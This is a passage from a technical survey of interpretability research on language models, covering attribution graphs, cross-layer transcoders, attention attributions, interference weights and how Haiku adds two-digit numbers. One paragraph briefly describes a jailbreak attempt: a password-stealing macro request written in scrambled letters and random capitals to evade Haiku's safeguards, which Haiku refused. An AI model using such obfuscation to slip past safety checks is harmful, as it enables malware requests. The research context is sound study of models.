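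For an example graph from the 18-layer model's largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT), completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. The replacement score is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the input at each step comes from errors, 64% of the influence remains after two steps. With separate transcoders for each layer, the same prompt gave nearly the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of 0.37.

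In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a newer kind of CLT on the open model Qwen3-8B-Base. Averaged over 100 prompts, the scores were 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement, so here too almost two fifths of the influence on the output began at error terms. The models and prompts differ too much for these scores to show progress since 2025.

These scores apply to unpruned graphs, which nobody can read. For one acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default pruning reduced it to 55 nodes and its completeness to 0.70. A graph can also score well even if no one can interpret its features. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

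### Why did the model look there?

Some of the failures come from holding attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku correctly chose B, and the graph attributed this answer to features active on the tokens after "(B)". The graph showed that a head had copied information from option B, but not why the head had attended to B instead of A or C. It therefore didn't explain how the model chose the right option, which was the skill in question.

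Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of this gap four months later. A head decides where to attend by giving each pair of tokens a score. The *query* token is the one that receives information, and the *key* token is the one that may supply it. If x_q and x_k are their vectors, the score is:

score = x_qᵀMx_k

M is a matrix specific to the head. Kamath and colleagues wrote each vector as a sum of features from an SAE and multiplied out the product. Apart from some terms for offsets and errors, the score becomes:

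score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ(vᵢᵀMvⱼ)

Here vᵢ and aᵢ are the direction and strength of a feature at the query token, and vⱼ and aⱼ are the direction and strength of a feature at the key token. Each term measures how strongly one pair of features draws the head's attention. Kamath and colleagues call these terms *QK attributions*. They also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge to find which heads to examine.

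For the World War II question, the important heads attended to tokens with a "correct answer" feature, and more strongly when the context required a multiple-choice answer. Moving this feature from one option to another changed the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully work out how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error terms hid some of the inputs to the "correct answer" features.

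The method also revealed a procedure the researchers hadn't expected. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another set did so if they clashed. The researchers found no clear sign that the model first retrieved the colour of bananas and compared it with "yellow". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped the model judge whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that it had first calculated the sum. A catalogue would therefore need separate entries for working out an answer and checking one, even though both could be labelled "addition".

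The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To explain attention, Kamath and colleagues placed SAE features at every layer, which breaks the routes into single steps. But this brought back the nonlinear MLP layers that transcoders had removed, and the edges through them may now be specific to the prompt. They also tried multi-token transcoders, which replace attention layers with sparse features much as ordinary transcoders replace MLP layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs.

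QK attributions also don't fully explain an attention pattern. How much a head attends to one token depends on the scores of the others, so a token may get the most attention because the others scored low. Researchers can look up those other scores, but so far they have to search through them by hand.

### Missing causes and silent features

An error term is the part of the MLP's output that the CLT failed to predict, so it can influence other nodes but has no incoming edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request for a password-stealing macro, written in scrambled letters and random capitals to get past Haiku's safeguards. Haiku refused, and its refusal features were active, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace how the model had recognised the request.

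They suspect that the scrambled text was too unlike the CLT's training data. This is a serious weakness for a catalogue meant to reveal unsuspected abilities, because the features are likely to account for the least on unusual inputs, which testers have also examined the least.

An attribution graph also misses suppressed features, because it includes only active ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks it a question. They stay active for an invented name, such as Michael Batkin, but a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress them, and the model answers. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Jordan has to mention that the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph for that question omits them.

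Researchers can add a silent feature to the graph if they already suspect that it matters. They found the "can't answer" features by pairing prompts about known and unknown people and focusing on features that were active on at least one prompt in each pair. This works well when someone can think of the right comparison, but researchers use attribution graphs partly to avoid guessing the mechanism beforehand. Haiku's largest CLT has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active on each token, so researchers can't check all the silent ones by hand.

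### Same output, different procedure

Even if the CLT predicted every MLP output perfectly, it could compute them differently from the model, just as two programs can sort the same list with different algorithms. A replacement is *mechanistically faithful* if it uses the same mechanisms as the original.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a simple network that computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on random lists learned the same two ReLU terms for each number. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, appear in 5% of the training examples. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

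Anyone reading the transcoder would conclude that the original network had memorised this list, when the network processes it like any other list. The same mistake about a chess model would be to report that it matches positions against old games when it works out the moves.

Olah almost eliminated the extra feature by also training the transcoder to match how the original's outputs change when its inputs change slightly. He describes the result as very preliminary. He notes that a transcoder has to match the original after every layer, which limits how far its procedure can differ from the original's.

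In real models, researchers can check faithfulness by making the same change to activations in the local replacement model and the original model, then comparing the effects on later layers. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over subsequent layers. Larger cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which reconstruct activations better, were no more faithful by this measure and seemed slightly less so.

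The graphs did better at predicting which features influence which others. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the first feature in the original model. A graph is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, but each step of a long chain needs its own test.

### Do CLTs skip steps?

Ameisen and colleagues noticed one possible case of unfaithfulness in the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With one transcoder per layer, the graph contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The CLT merged them into features at layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the two kinds of feature reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph didn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the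 model, the CLT graph leaves out part of the procedure.

Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the training loss encourages omissions like this. The loss includes a penalty that depends on the length of dᵢ, the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the joined vector has length √9 = 3. Nine features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 9. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes the results of later steps directly than when the CLT represents those steps with their own features.

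They built a two-layer network by hand to show this happening. Its four inputs a, b, c and d are each +1 or −1, and it works out whether a differs from b *and* c differs from d. The first layer computes:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. In the same way, g and h show whether c and d differ. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features detected the four input combinations for which the answer is "yes" and wrote the answer directly, replacing the two-step calculation with a lookup table. A transcoder trained separately on the second layer did read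 the intermediate results e to h.

A commenter on the original post objected that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing inputs other than +1 and −1. A co-author replied that two circuits could agree on every input and still differ internally, as different methods of multiplication do. The commenter's standard would be enough for a catalogue that only had to predict what a model can do, but a catalogue of procedures must also match how the model computes its answers.

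A 16-row lookup table is easy to learn, but language models have far too many possible inputs for a complete one, so Lange and colleagues looked for signs of the same shortcut in real models. In their CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while transcoders for separate layers showed no such imbalance. In a public CLT for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions to the output came from the first two layers. But in Zhuo and colleagues' CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, the middle layers had the most active features. The early layers still had more than their difficulty would suggest, and the last layer had about one, which fits a weaker form of the argument.

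The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different accounts of the same behaviour. Gemma-2-2B can reproduce the MIT License, a software licence, and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". In the CLT's graph, this looks like pure memorisation. The graph from separate transcoders includes features that are active on lists of present-tense verbs and promote another verb in the same form. When Lange and colleagues suppressed these features, the model produced "selling" instead of "sell", and the effect was similar on a licence they had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the CLT.

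They acknowledge that nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and that some of the structure could be an artefact of the separate transcoders. Still, the intervention changed the output of Gemma itself, on text it couldn't have memorised. This is good evidence that the model has a general mechanism for verb forms, and that a catalogue based on this CLT's graph would have omitted it.

Lange and colleagues suggest penalising the output directions to each layer separately, so that the penalty would no longer favour features that write to many layers. They hadn't tried this, but another commenter had on CLTs for Qwen 3, and saw little difference in how the active features were spread over the layers.

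### Finding a plan

Despite these problems, researchers have used graphs to find procedures that they could confirm in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Haiku ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the word's features, it wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

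*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turns this observation into a test with two conditions. By this test, a model plans if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it to produce that word, and if the same representation causes it to choose earlier words that fit. Being able to read a future word from the activations isn't enough. When a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, one could probably predict many of its later outputs from its activations, but counting doesn't require planning.

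They tested five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to determine the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the other two fell in between.

Hanna and Ameisen drew the graphs with a separate transcoder for each layer, which avoids the CLT's bias toward skipping layers. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" activated features for "say a/an", which promoted "an". To test this on the whole set of prompts, they searched automatically for features that were active on the last word and represented the planned noun. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to output "an" where they had been right. Multiplying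 them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had been wrong, while multiplying random features didn't help. The effects on prompts that required "a" were close to zero, perhaps because "a" is the usual choice and doesn't require planning.

A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features again but held all other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained. The intervention worked much less well and did harm as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through intermediate features, as the graph had indicated.

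The plans they found were short. The larger Qwen models completed more than half of the couplets with a correct rhyme and often identified the rhyme in advance, but unlike Haiku, they didn't choose the earlier words of the line to fit it. "Plans ahead" would therefore be too broad a catalogue entry for these models. Even the narrower entry "chooses the article to fit a planned noun" would need a measure of how reliably a model does this. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had planning features that worked when boosted, but far fewer of these features were active when the models wrongly said "a".

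## Can the connections between features be read without any prompt?

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but the virtual weights between its features are the same for all prompts. If researchers could read these weights for every pair of features, they would have a wiring diagram of the whole model, and might find skills that nobody had thought to write a prompt for. Reading the weights has worked well for adding two small numbers. Elsewhere, much of the diagram is noise, and researchers have mostly had to use text to filter it out.

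### From one edge to a global weight

Take a source feature s and a later target feature t at the same token, in a model where each layer has its own transcoder. If aₛ is the source's activation, dₛ its output direction and eₜ the target's input direction, the source's direct contribution to the target is:

contribution = aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

The activation changes from prompt to prompt. The dot product doesn't, so researchers can calculate it without running the model. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs one more step because its features write to several layers. If the source reads at layer l and the target reads at layer m, the target receives everything the source writes from layer l up to layer m − 1. The virtual weight is the dot product of that sum with the target's input direction:

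Vₛₜ = (dₛ,ₗ + dₛ,ₗ₊₁ + … + dₛ,ₘ₋₁) · eₜ

For example, in a stream with only two dimensions, a layer-3 feature might write (0.2, 0.1) to layer 3 and (0.3, 0) to layer 4, which add up to (0.5, 0.1). If a layer-5 feature has the input direction (1, 2), the virtual weight between them is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. When the layer-3 feature has strength 4, the layer-5 feature receives 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from it.

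The virtual weight covers only how features affect each other at a single token. Connections through attention heads also have a constant part, but their effect also depends on where the heads attend.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda split edges into an input-dependent and an input-invariant factor to answer questions that an experiment on one sentence leaves open. For example, such an experiment might show that a "Polish surname" feature activates some later feature, but not whether an English surname would do the same or whether a Polish surname always does. The input-invariant factor helps with both questions, because one can look up the later feature's connections to every other feature.

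They also applied the idea to the model's vocabulary by taking the dot product of a feature's input direction with each token's vector. The resulting scores, which they call a *de-embedding*, show which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, an early open model, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

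Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what certain features do without looking at any text that activates them. They could see the features' activations on numbered prompts, but not the words. One feature in the ninth of GPT-2 small's twelve layers received input from semicolon features at the current token, and from features for surnames, years and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that it was active on semicolons inside citations. When they looked at the text, the examples that activated the feature most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The guess is impressive, but it didn't come from the weights alone, because they used activations on the hidden prompts to choose which of the feature's many connections to follow.

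Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) developed much the same approach in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. They call the constancy of the weights *edge invariance*, and conclude from it that if the main source of a feature's activity is active again in a new text, we can largely expect the feature to be active too, unless something new suppresses it.

Their example from GPT-2 small shows why the exception matters. One feature is active inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature activates it and a closing-bracket feature suppresses it, both mainly through the same attention head. In the string "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", the inner bracket has closed by the token "3", but the outer one is still open. At that token, the opening brackets contributed 314% of the feature's final activity, and suppression, mostly from the closing bracket, removed the excess.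 Reading only the positive connections would lead someone to expect the feature to stay active even after all the brackets had closed.

### Labelling features from their weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used weights to describe individual SAE features in the open models Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They compared each feature's input direction with the model's input tokens, as in a de-embedding, and its output direction with the output tokens. They also calculated how the feature would affect the next attention layer, by changing either what the feature's own token attends to or how much later tokens attend to that token.

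Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its ten top tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its effect was concentrated on few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the features in the two Gemma models met these criteria, most of them in the early and late layers. In Llama, hardly any did in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. The exact shares depend on cut-offs set partly by inspection, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when Liu and Deng moved them.

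In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer, deleting a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than deleting a comparable non-semantic feature did. Features that appeared important for attention based on the weights also had much larger effects on attention than matched features did. So weights can be used to correctly predict what a feature does, including roles in attention that its top-activating texts wouldn't reveal.

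These descriptions cover only a feature's next step, which limits their use in a catalogue of skills. "Raises the score of 'frozen'" and "attracts attention from later tokens" are useful descriptions of individual parts, but a skill like translation takes many steps. Most middle-layer features in Gemma also fail the token test, so their roles depend on which other features they influence. Describing those roles requires the weights between features, which are much harder to read.

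### Why there are connections that the model doesn't use

In the earlier example, three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If a network only has to pass each feature on unchanged, the ideal weights are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 to the other two. But because the directions overlap, the virtual weights to the other two are −0.5. These six weights of −0.5 are a side effect of fitting three features into two dimensions, not connections that training added because they were useful.

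Some connections exist in the network but are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. Researchers call them *interference weights*. A large model has a huge number of them because millions of features share a residual stream with at most tens of thousands of dimensions. Two features that never occur in the same text can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in their 18-layer model, and many of the connected features had no clear relation to games.

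Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied the problem in small networks where they knew which connections were real. They trained two networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The real connections were clearly positive in both, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In this simple case, the real weights were also larger, so one could discard the small ones. When the networks had to learn a more complicated set of connections, real and interference weights overlapped in size, as they appear to do in language models, so no cut-off could separate them.

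One definition Olah and colleagues consider keeps only the weights whose removal, one at a time, makes the model worse. But the 30 million features of the largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku form hundreds of trillions of pairs, and each test would require running the model on a lot of text. They call interference weights possibly "the fundamental bottleneck" for global analysis, and explain that Anthropic's researchers turned to attribution graphs largely to avoid them.

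It isn't certain that a catalogue should leave out interference weights. Olah and colleagues think safety researchers can probably ignore them, but stress that this claim needs scrutiny. The weights do affect the model, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. An unusual prompt could activate two features that had never been active together, and the weight between them would then matter. A catalogue without interference weights might describe what the model learned to do but fail to predict what it does on such a prompt.

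### Weighting connections by use

One cheap way to filter the weights is to ask how often each connection gets used. Ameisen and colleagues describe two scores that do this. The first, *expected residual attribution* (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed, multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only tokens where the target is active:

ERA = E[aₛ × 1(aₜ > 0)] × Vₛₜ

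E is the average over all tokens in a large sample of text, and 1(aₜ > 0) is 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so the second score, *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA), gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

TWERA = (E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]) × Vₛₜ

Three invented connections in a sample of 1,000 tokens illustrate how the scores work. The first, from "Korean text" to "HTTP request", has a large weight, but the two features are never active together. The second, from "chess" to "say a chess piece", has a small weight, but the target is active with strength 2 on ten tokens, and on eight of these the source is active with strength 5. The third is based on a real mechanism from the last section, in which Haiku's features for familiar names suppress a "can't answer" feature.

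| Connection | Virtual weight | Tokens where both are active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Korean text" → "HTTP request" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "chess" → "say a chess piece" | 0.1 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| "familiar name" → "can't answer" | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the chess connection, the source's average in the ERA formula is 8 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.04, and multiplying by the weight gives a score of 0.004. For TWERA, E[aₛaₜ] is 8 × 5 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.08 and E[aₜ] is 10 × 2 / 1,000 = 0.02. Their ratio is 4, and multiplying by the weight gives a score of 0.4.

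Both scores correctly remove the first connection and keep the second. But they also remove the third, which keeps the model from declining to answer questions about Michael Jordan. That suppression works so well that the two features are never active together, and the scores would register suppression only if it weakened the target without turning it off.

The example also shows an advantage of TWERA for finding rare skills. If the same chess tokens were spread over a million tokens of text instead of a thousand, ERA would fall to a thousandth of its value, while TWERA would stay at 0.4. But the sample has to contain some chess. Both formulas give a score of zero to a connection that the model uses only for writing exploits if nothing in the sample activates both features.

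When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the "say a game name" feature by TWERA instead of raw virtual weight, many more of them made sense. The ranking kept a feature for the sport of ultimate frisbee, which already had a large virtual weight, and dropped many unrelated features. But it also gave high scores to many connections with extremely small virtual weights, so TWERA does more than remove noise from the weights. Its ranking depends heavily on which features occur together, which can happen without one causing the other. Both TWERA and the raw weights also leave out everything that passes through attention heads.

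### Adding two numbers

Researchers can look only at features that are active in a narrow domain, instead of scoring every connection. If two features both take part in addition, the weight between them is less likely to be interference. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept the features that were active on at least ten prompts and calculated the virtual weights between them.

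To see what each feature does, they drew a grid with a along one side and b along the other, and marked the sums for which the feature was active at the "=" token. A feature for one of the two numbers appears as stripes parallel to a side of the grid, a feature for a particular total appears as a diagonal line, and a feature that depends on the last digits of both numbers appears as regularly spaced points. Within this domain, the grid completely describes when the feature is active, so nobody has to guess a label from examples.

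The features fall into three main groups. *Operand features* respond to a property of one of the two numbers, such as ending in 9 or being near 59. *Lookup-table features* respond to a combination, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, which Ameisen and colleagues write as "_6 + _9". *Sum features* respond to a property of the total, such as ending in 5 or being about 92.

For 36 + 59, Haiku uses these groups along parallel paths:

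1. Operand features represent the last digits, 6 and 9, and the approximate sizes of the two numbers.
2. The "_6 + _9" feature combines the last digits, while less precise lookup-table features combine the sizes.
3. Sum features represent a total that ends in 5 and a total of about 92.
4. Together these activate a feature for totals ending in 95, and the model answers 95.

The lookup-table step may look unnecessary. Why doesn't a sum feature just read the two numbers? The reason is that a feature adds up its inputs before it applies its threshold. Let u(x) be what it receives from the first number, v(y) what it receives from the second, and c a constant. The number it compares with zero is then:

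p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + c

It follows, for example, that:

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

Both sides equal u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c. A feature for "the total is 5" must be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both terms on the left must be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the total isn't 5. Therefore, no single feature of this kind can detect a total directly from the two numbers.

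The "_6 + _9" feature doesn't have this problem. If it is active for 36 + 59 and 16 + 29, it should also be active for 36 + 29 and 16 + 59, since these pairs have the same last digits. Ameisen and colleagues call this rule the parallelogram constraint. A later sum feature can then combine all the digit pairs whose total ends in 5, such as 6 and 9, 7 and 8, or 1 and 4. The constraint applies to both the CLT's features and the model's own neurons, which is a reason to expect some intermediate step in Haiku itself, even though CLTs can sometimes produce lookup tables that the original model doesn't use.

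Ameisen and colleagues tested the paths by setting each group of features in turn to the negative of its usual activity while Haiku worked on 36 + 59. Reversing the feature for a last digit of 6 suppressed the "_6 + _9" feature and the sum features that depend on it, but left the estimate of about 92 mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98, as one would expect if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. They warn against reading much into this, because reversing the feature for 9 gave 91 instead of the expected 92. Reversing the features for approximate size suppressed the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path.

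Most of the virtual weights made sense once the features were restricted to addition. Operand features connect to lookup-table features, which connect to sum features, which promote the answer. This is the same structure as in the graph for 36 + 59, but it covers the whole domain. The method also worked on the 18-layer model, where 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition.

### A bag of heuristics

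When Haiku adds two numbers, almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers. Before that, many features promote partial answers. The "_6 + _9" feature directly promotes every number ending in 5, and the size features promote every number in a certain range. Haiku gives the right answer because both kinds of feature promote it. A catalogue entry for this skill therefore couldn't just describe Haiku as adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens.

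Nikankin and colleagues had described addition in a similar way, as a "bag of heuristics", after studying individual neurons. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Nikankin's group also found units that respond to one of the numbers and units that respond to the result, with different degrees of precision. Ameisen and colleagues add the lookup-table features that link the two kinds of unit. Neurons and CLT features are very different units, so this agreement makes it unlikely that the main idea is a side effect of the CLT.

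In a third study, Kantamneni and Tegmark started instead from how models represent numbers and found patterns that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They proposed that the model calculates with each pattern separately and combines the results at the end. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as broadly compatible with this, but some important ones, such as a feature for totals that start with 95, don't fit a repeating pattern. They also caution that CLT features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

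An entry that lists the heuristics would suggest where to look for mistakes. We might expect a model that used the school method to add longer numbers just as reliably. But if the model uses a lookup table for last digits and an estimate of the sum's size, its accuracy should depend on whether the estimate is close enough to pick out one number with the right last digit. This makes addition the best example so far of a skill whose procedure researchers have read across a whole domain.

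### Why addition is a special case

This study was possible because one can list every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Most skills involve too many possible inputs to list, as with chess positions or programs that have a security flaw. For these skills, no grid could describe a feature completely, and a sample of texts could miss the ones that matter. The 10,000 prompts also share one wording, so they don't show whether the same connections handle a sum in a word problem.

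Much of the calculation also takes place at the "=" token. Once attention has brought both numbers there, the later features can influence each other directly through virtual weights. A skill like writing a rhyming poem uses information from many tokens, and the weights between features at one token leave out how that information moves between tokens.

Restricting the features also requires someone to choose the domain first, so this method is unlikely to turn up a skill that nobody suspected.

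An earlier study by Dunefsky and colleagues had a similarly small domain. They gave GPT-2 small 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", one for each year from 1700 to 1799, which the model tends to continue with a later year. They found layer-10 features that are active for a certain range of years and promote the years after it. The strongest fixed connections to these features through one attention head came from features for two-digit numbers, although such numbers make up only 100 of the model's more than 50,000 tokens. A handful of transcoder features reproduced most of the model's performance. Again, the researchers knew the task in advance and could list every prompt.

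Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, tried to select the features that belong to a broader domain, biology. They ran the model on a biology textbook and on textbooks about history and geology, then kept features that were specific to biology. They connected features in neighbouring layers with a transcoder, whose weights gave them a fixed list of possible connections. But even after narrowing the domain, they didn't rely on the weights alone for the graphs in their results, and used activations from a particular sentence to determine which connections were in use. Their domain is also a body of concepts, and a model might represent all of them and still be bad at solving biology problems.

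### Interference in a very small language model

If filtering by domain doesn't generalise, an alternative is to identify the interference weights directly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, small enough for compute-intensive measurements. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave 331 million weights, over a hundred times the model's parameter count.

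The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only do harm. The model still predicts "E" because its output is the sum of three paths. The direct path from the current token and its position most strongly promotes "Mrs", the attention path promotes "ely", and the MLP path promotes "ATION". All three also give "E" a fairly high score, so "E" has the highest total.

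Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. *Effectiveness* estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is:

effectiveness = ½w² × E[a²p(1 − p)]

Here a is the source's activation and p is the probability the model gives the token. If the source's activation is always 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, while a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 has an effectiveness of 0.105. The smaller weight is more than 200 times as effective because the larger one promotes a token whose probability is close to zero.

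*Helpfulness* is the average amount by which the model's loss rises when the weight is removed. A negative value means the weight is harmful. Helpfulness is the more direct test, but researchers need a lot of text to measure it, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

Effectiveness worked well for "IN". The weight to "utions" scored about a thousand times lower than the best ones, and the weight to "E" rose to second place. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but in the middle of the range, effectiveness couldn't separate helpful weights from harmful ones. The size of a weight was a poor guide. The largest weights were the right ones for a feature that responds to Chinese text, but they promoted Arabic script for a feature that responds to French word endings.

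The method also handles suppression better than ERA and TWERA do. Turner and colleagues calculate whether a feature would have been active without the weight connecting it to a given token, so they also count weights that keep a feature off. This mattered for a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive weights came from positions in the text, but other inputs mostly cancelled these out. Line breaks themselves had only a weak positive weight, and the important weights were negative ones from other kinds of white space. Attention signals that the text is code at both line breaks and spaces, and the negative weights keep the feature off at the spaces.

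So the scores can explain individual features, but they didn't make the full list of weights readable. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.4. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 but still left about 50 million weights for a one-layer model. Keeping only 1%, roughly as many weights as the original model has parameters, hurt performance badly.

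Better scores probably wouldn't make much difference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Many of their effects are too close to zero to mean anything, so the total amount of help is more informative. Turner and colleagues estimate that the best 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of this total. That is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. Getting 99% of the help would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million. These estimates assume that the effects of removing individual weights can be added together.

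The model is unusual, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so the same percentages may not hold for a large model. But a large model has far more features, so the measurements that already took a lot of compute here would be much harder to make. Turner and colleagues suggest that scores that take less compute, like ERA and TWERA, will still be needed there.

### Fewer connections or different units

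Researchers can train a dictionary to have few connections instead of removing them afterwards. A *sparsely connected CLT* learns a mask along with its features. The mask contains a 1 or a 0 for every pair of features, and a 0 removes the connection for all prompts. Training penalises the number of 1s, so each feature depends on a limited set of earlier ones. The mask can keep negative weights, so in principle it also preserves connections through which one feature suppresses another.

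The number of possible connections is again a problem, because a simple version of the mask needs an entry for every pair of features. Narrow features make this worse. If a dictionary has a separate feature for each European capital, a later feature that responds to any of them needs dozens of connections instead of the one it would need with a single "European capital" feature. In a first trial on a six-layer model, many features never became active and the reconstruction was poor, so it is too early to judge the idea.

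A network forced to have few connections may also use a different procedure from the model it imitates, as CLTs may do when they skip steps. Turner and colleagues cite research that found a similar problem in models trained with sparse weights, where small, readable circuits did not always match the model's own computation.

Turner and colleagues put more hope in describing the model with different units. They suspect that their model looks complicated partly because they described it using individual tokens and features. If the model follows a rule such as "a token that ends a word leads to a token that begins a new one", their method has to express that rule as a huge number of weights between tokens. With one unit for word endings and another for word beginnings, a single weight might be enough. They don't know what the right units are, but they suggest that their scores could help researchers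 recognise them, because most of the weights between such units would be ineffective or harmful, and the helpful ones would be few enough to read.

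## Can many single-prompt graphs be combined into a catalogue?

Researchers who can't read a whole model from its weights can try to build a catalogue by tracing many single prompts, labelling each graph, and merging the graphs that show the same skill. Features that are never active together don't appear in the same graph, so this approach avoids many of the interference weights. The main obstacle has been labour. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives a figure of about two hours of an experienced researcher's time per prompt, citing a 2025 video panel. At that rate, 1,000 graphs would take one person about a year, working full-time. Language models can now do much of the labelling cheaply, but it is still hard to decide which graphs belong in the same entry, and a sample of prompts can easily miss a rare skill.

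### Labelling graphs automatically

One prompt often isn't enough to tell what a feature does. In the open model Gemma-2-2B, one feature is active on the last word of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". It might detect the word "is", or it might promote a word that could come next. Birardi and Paulo settle such questions with a method they call probe prompting:

1. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them, with a similar sentence structure.
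2. The pipeline runs the new prompts and records where each feature is most active.
3. Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles. A feature can detect one particular word, detect a family of related words, respond weakly to much of the prompt, or promote a word that comes next.
4. Features with the same role and the same name form a supernode.

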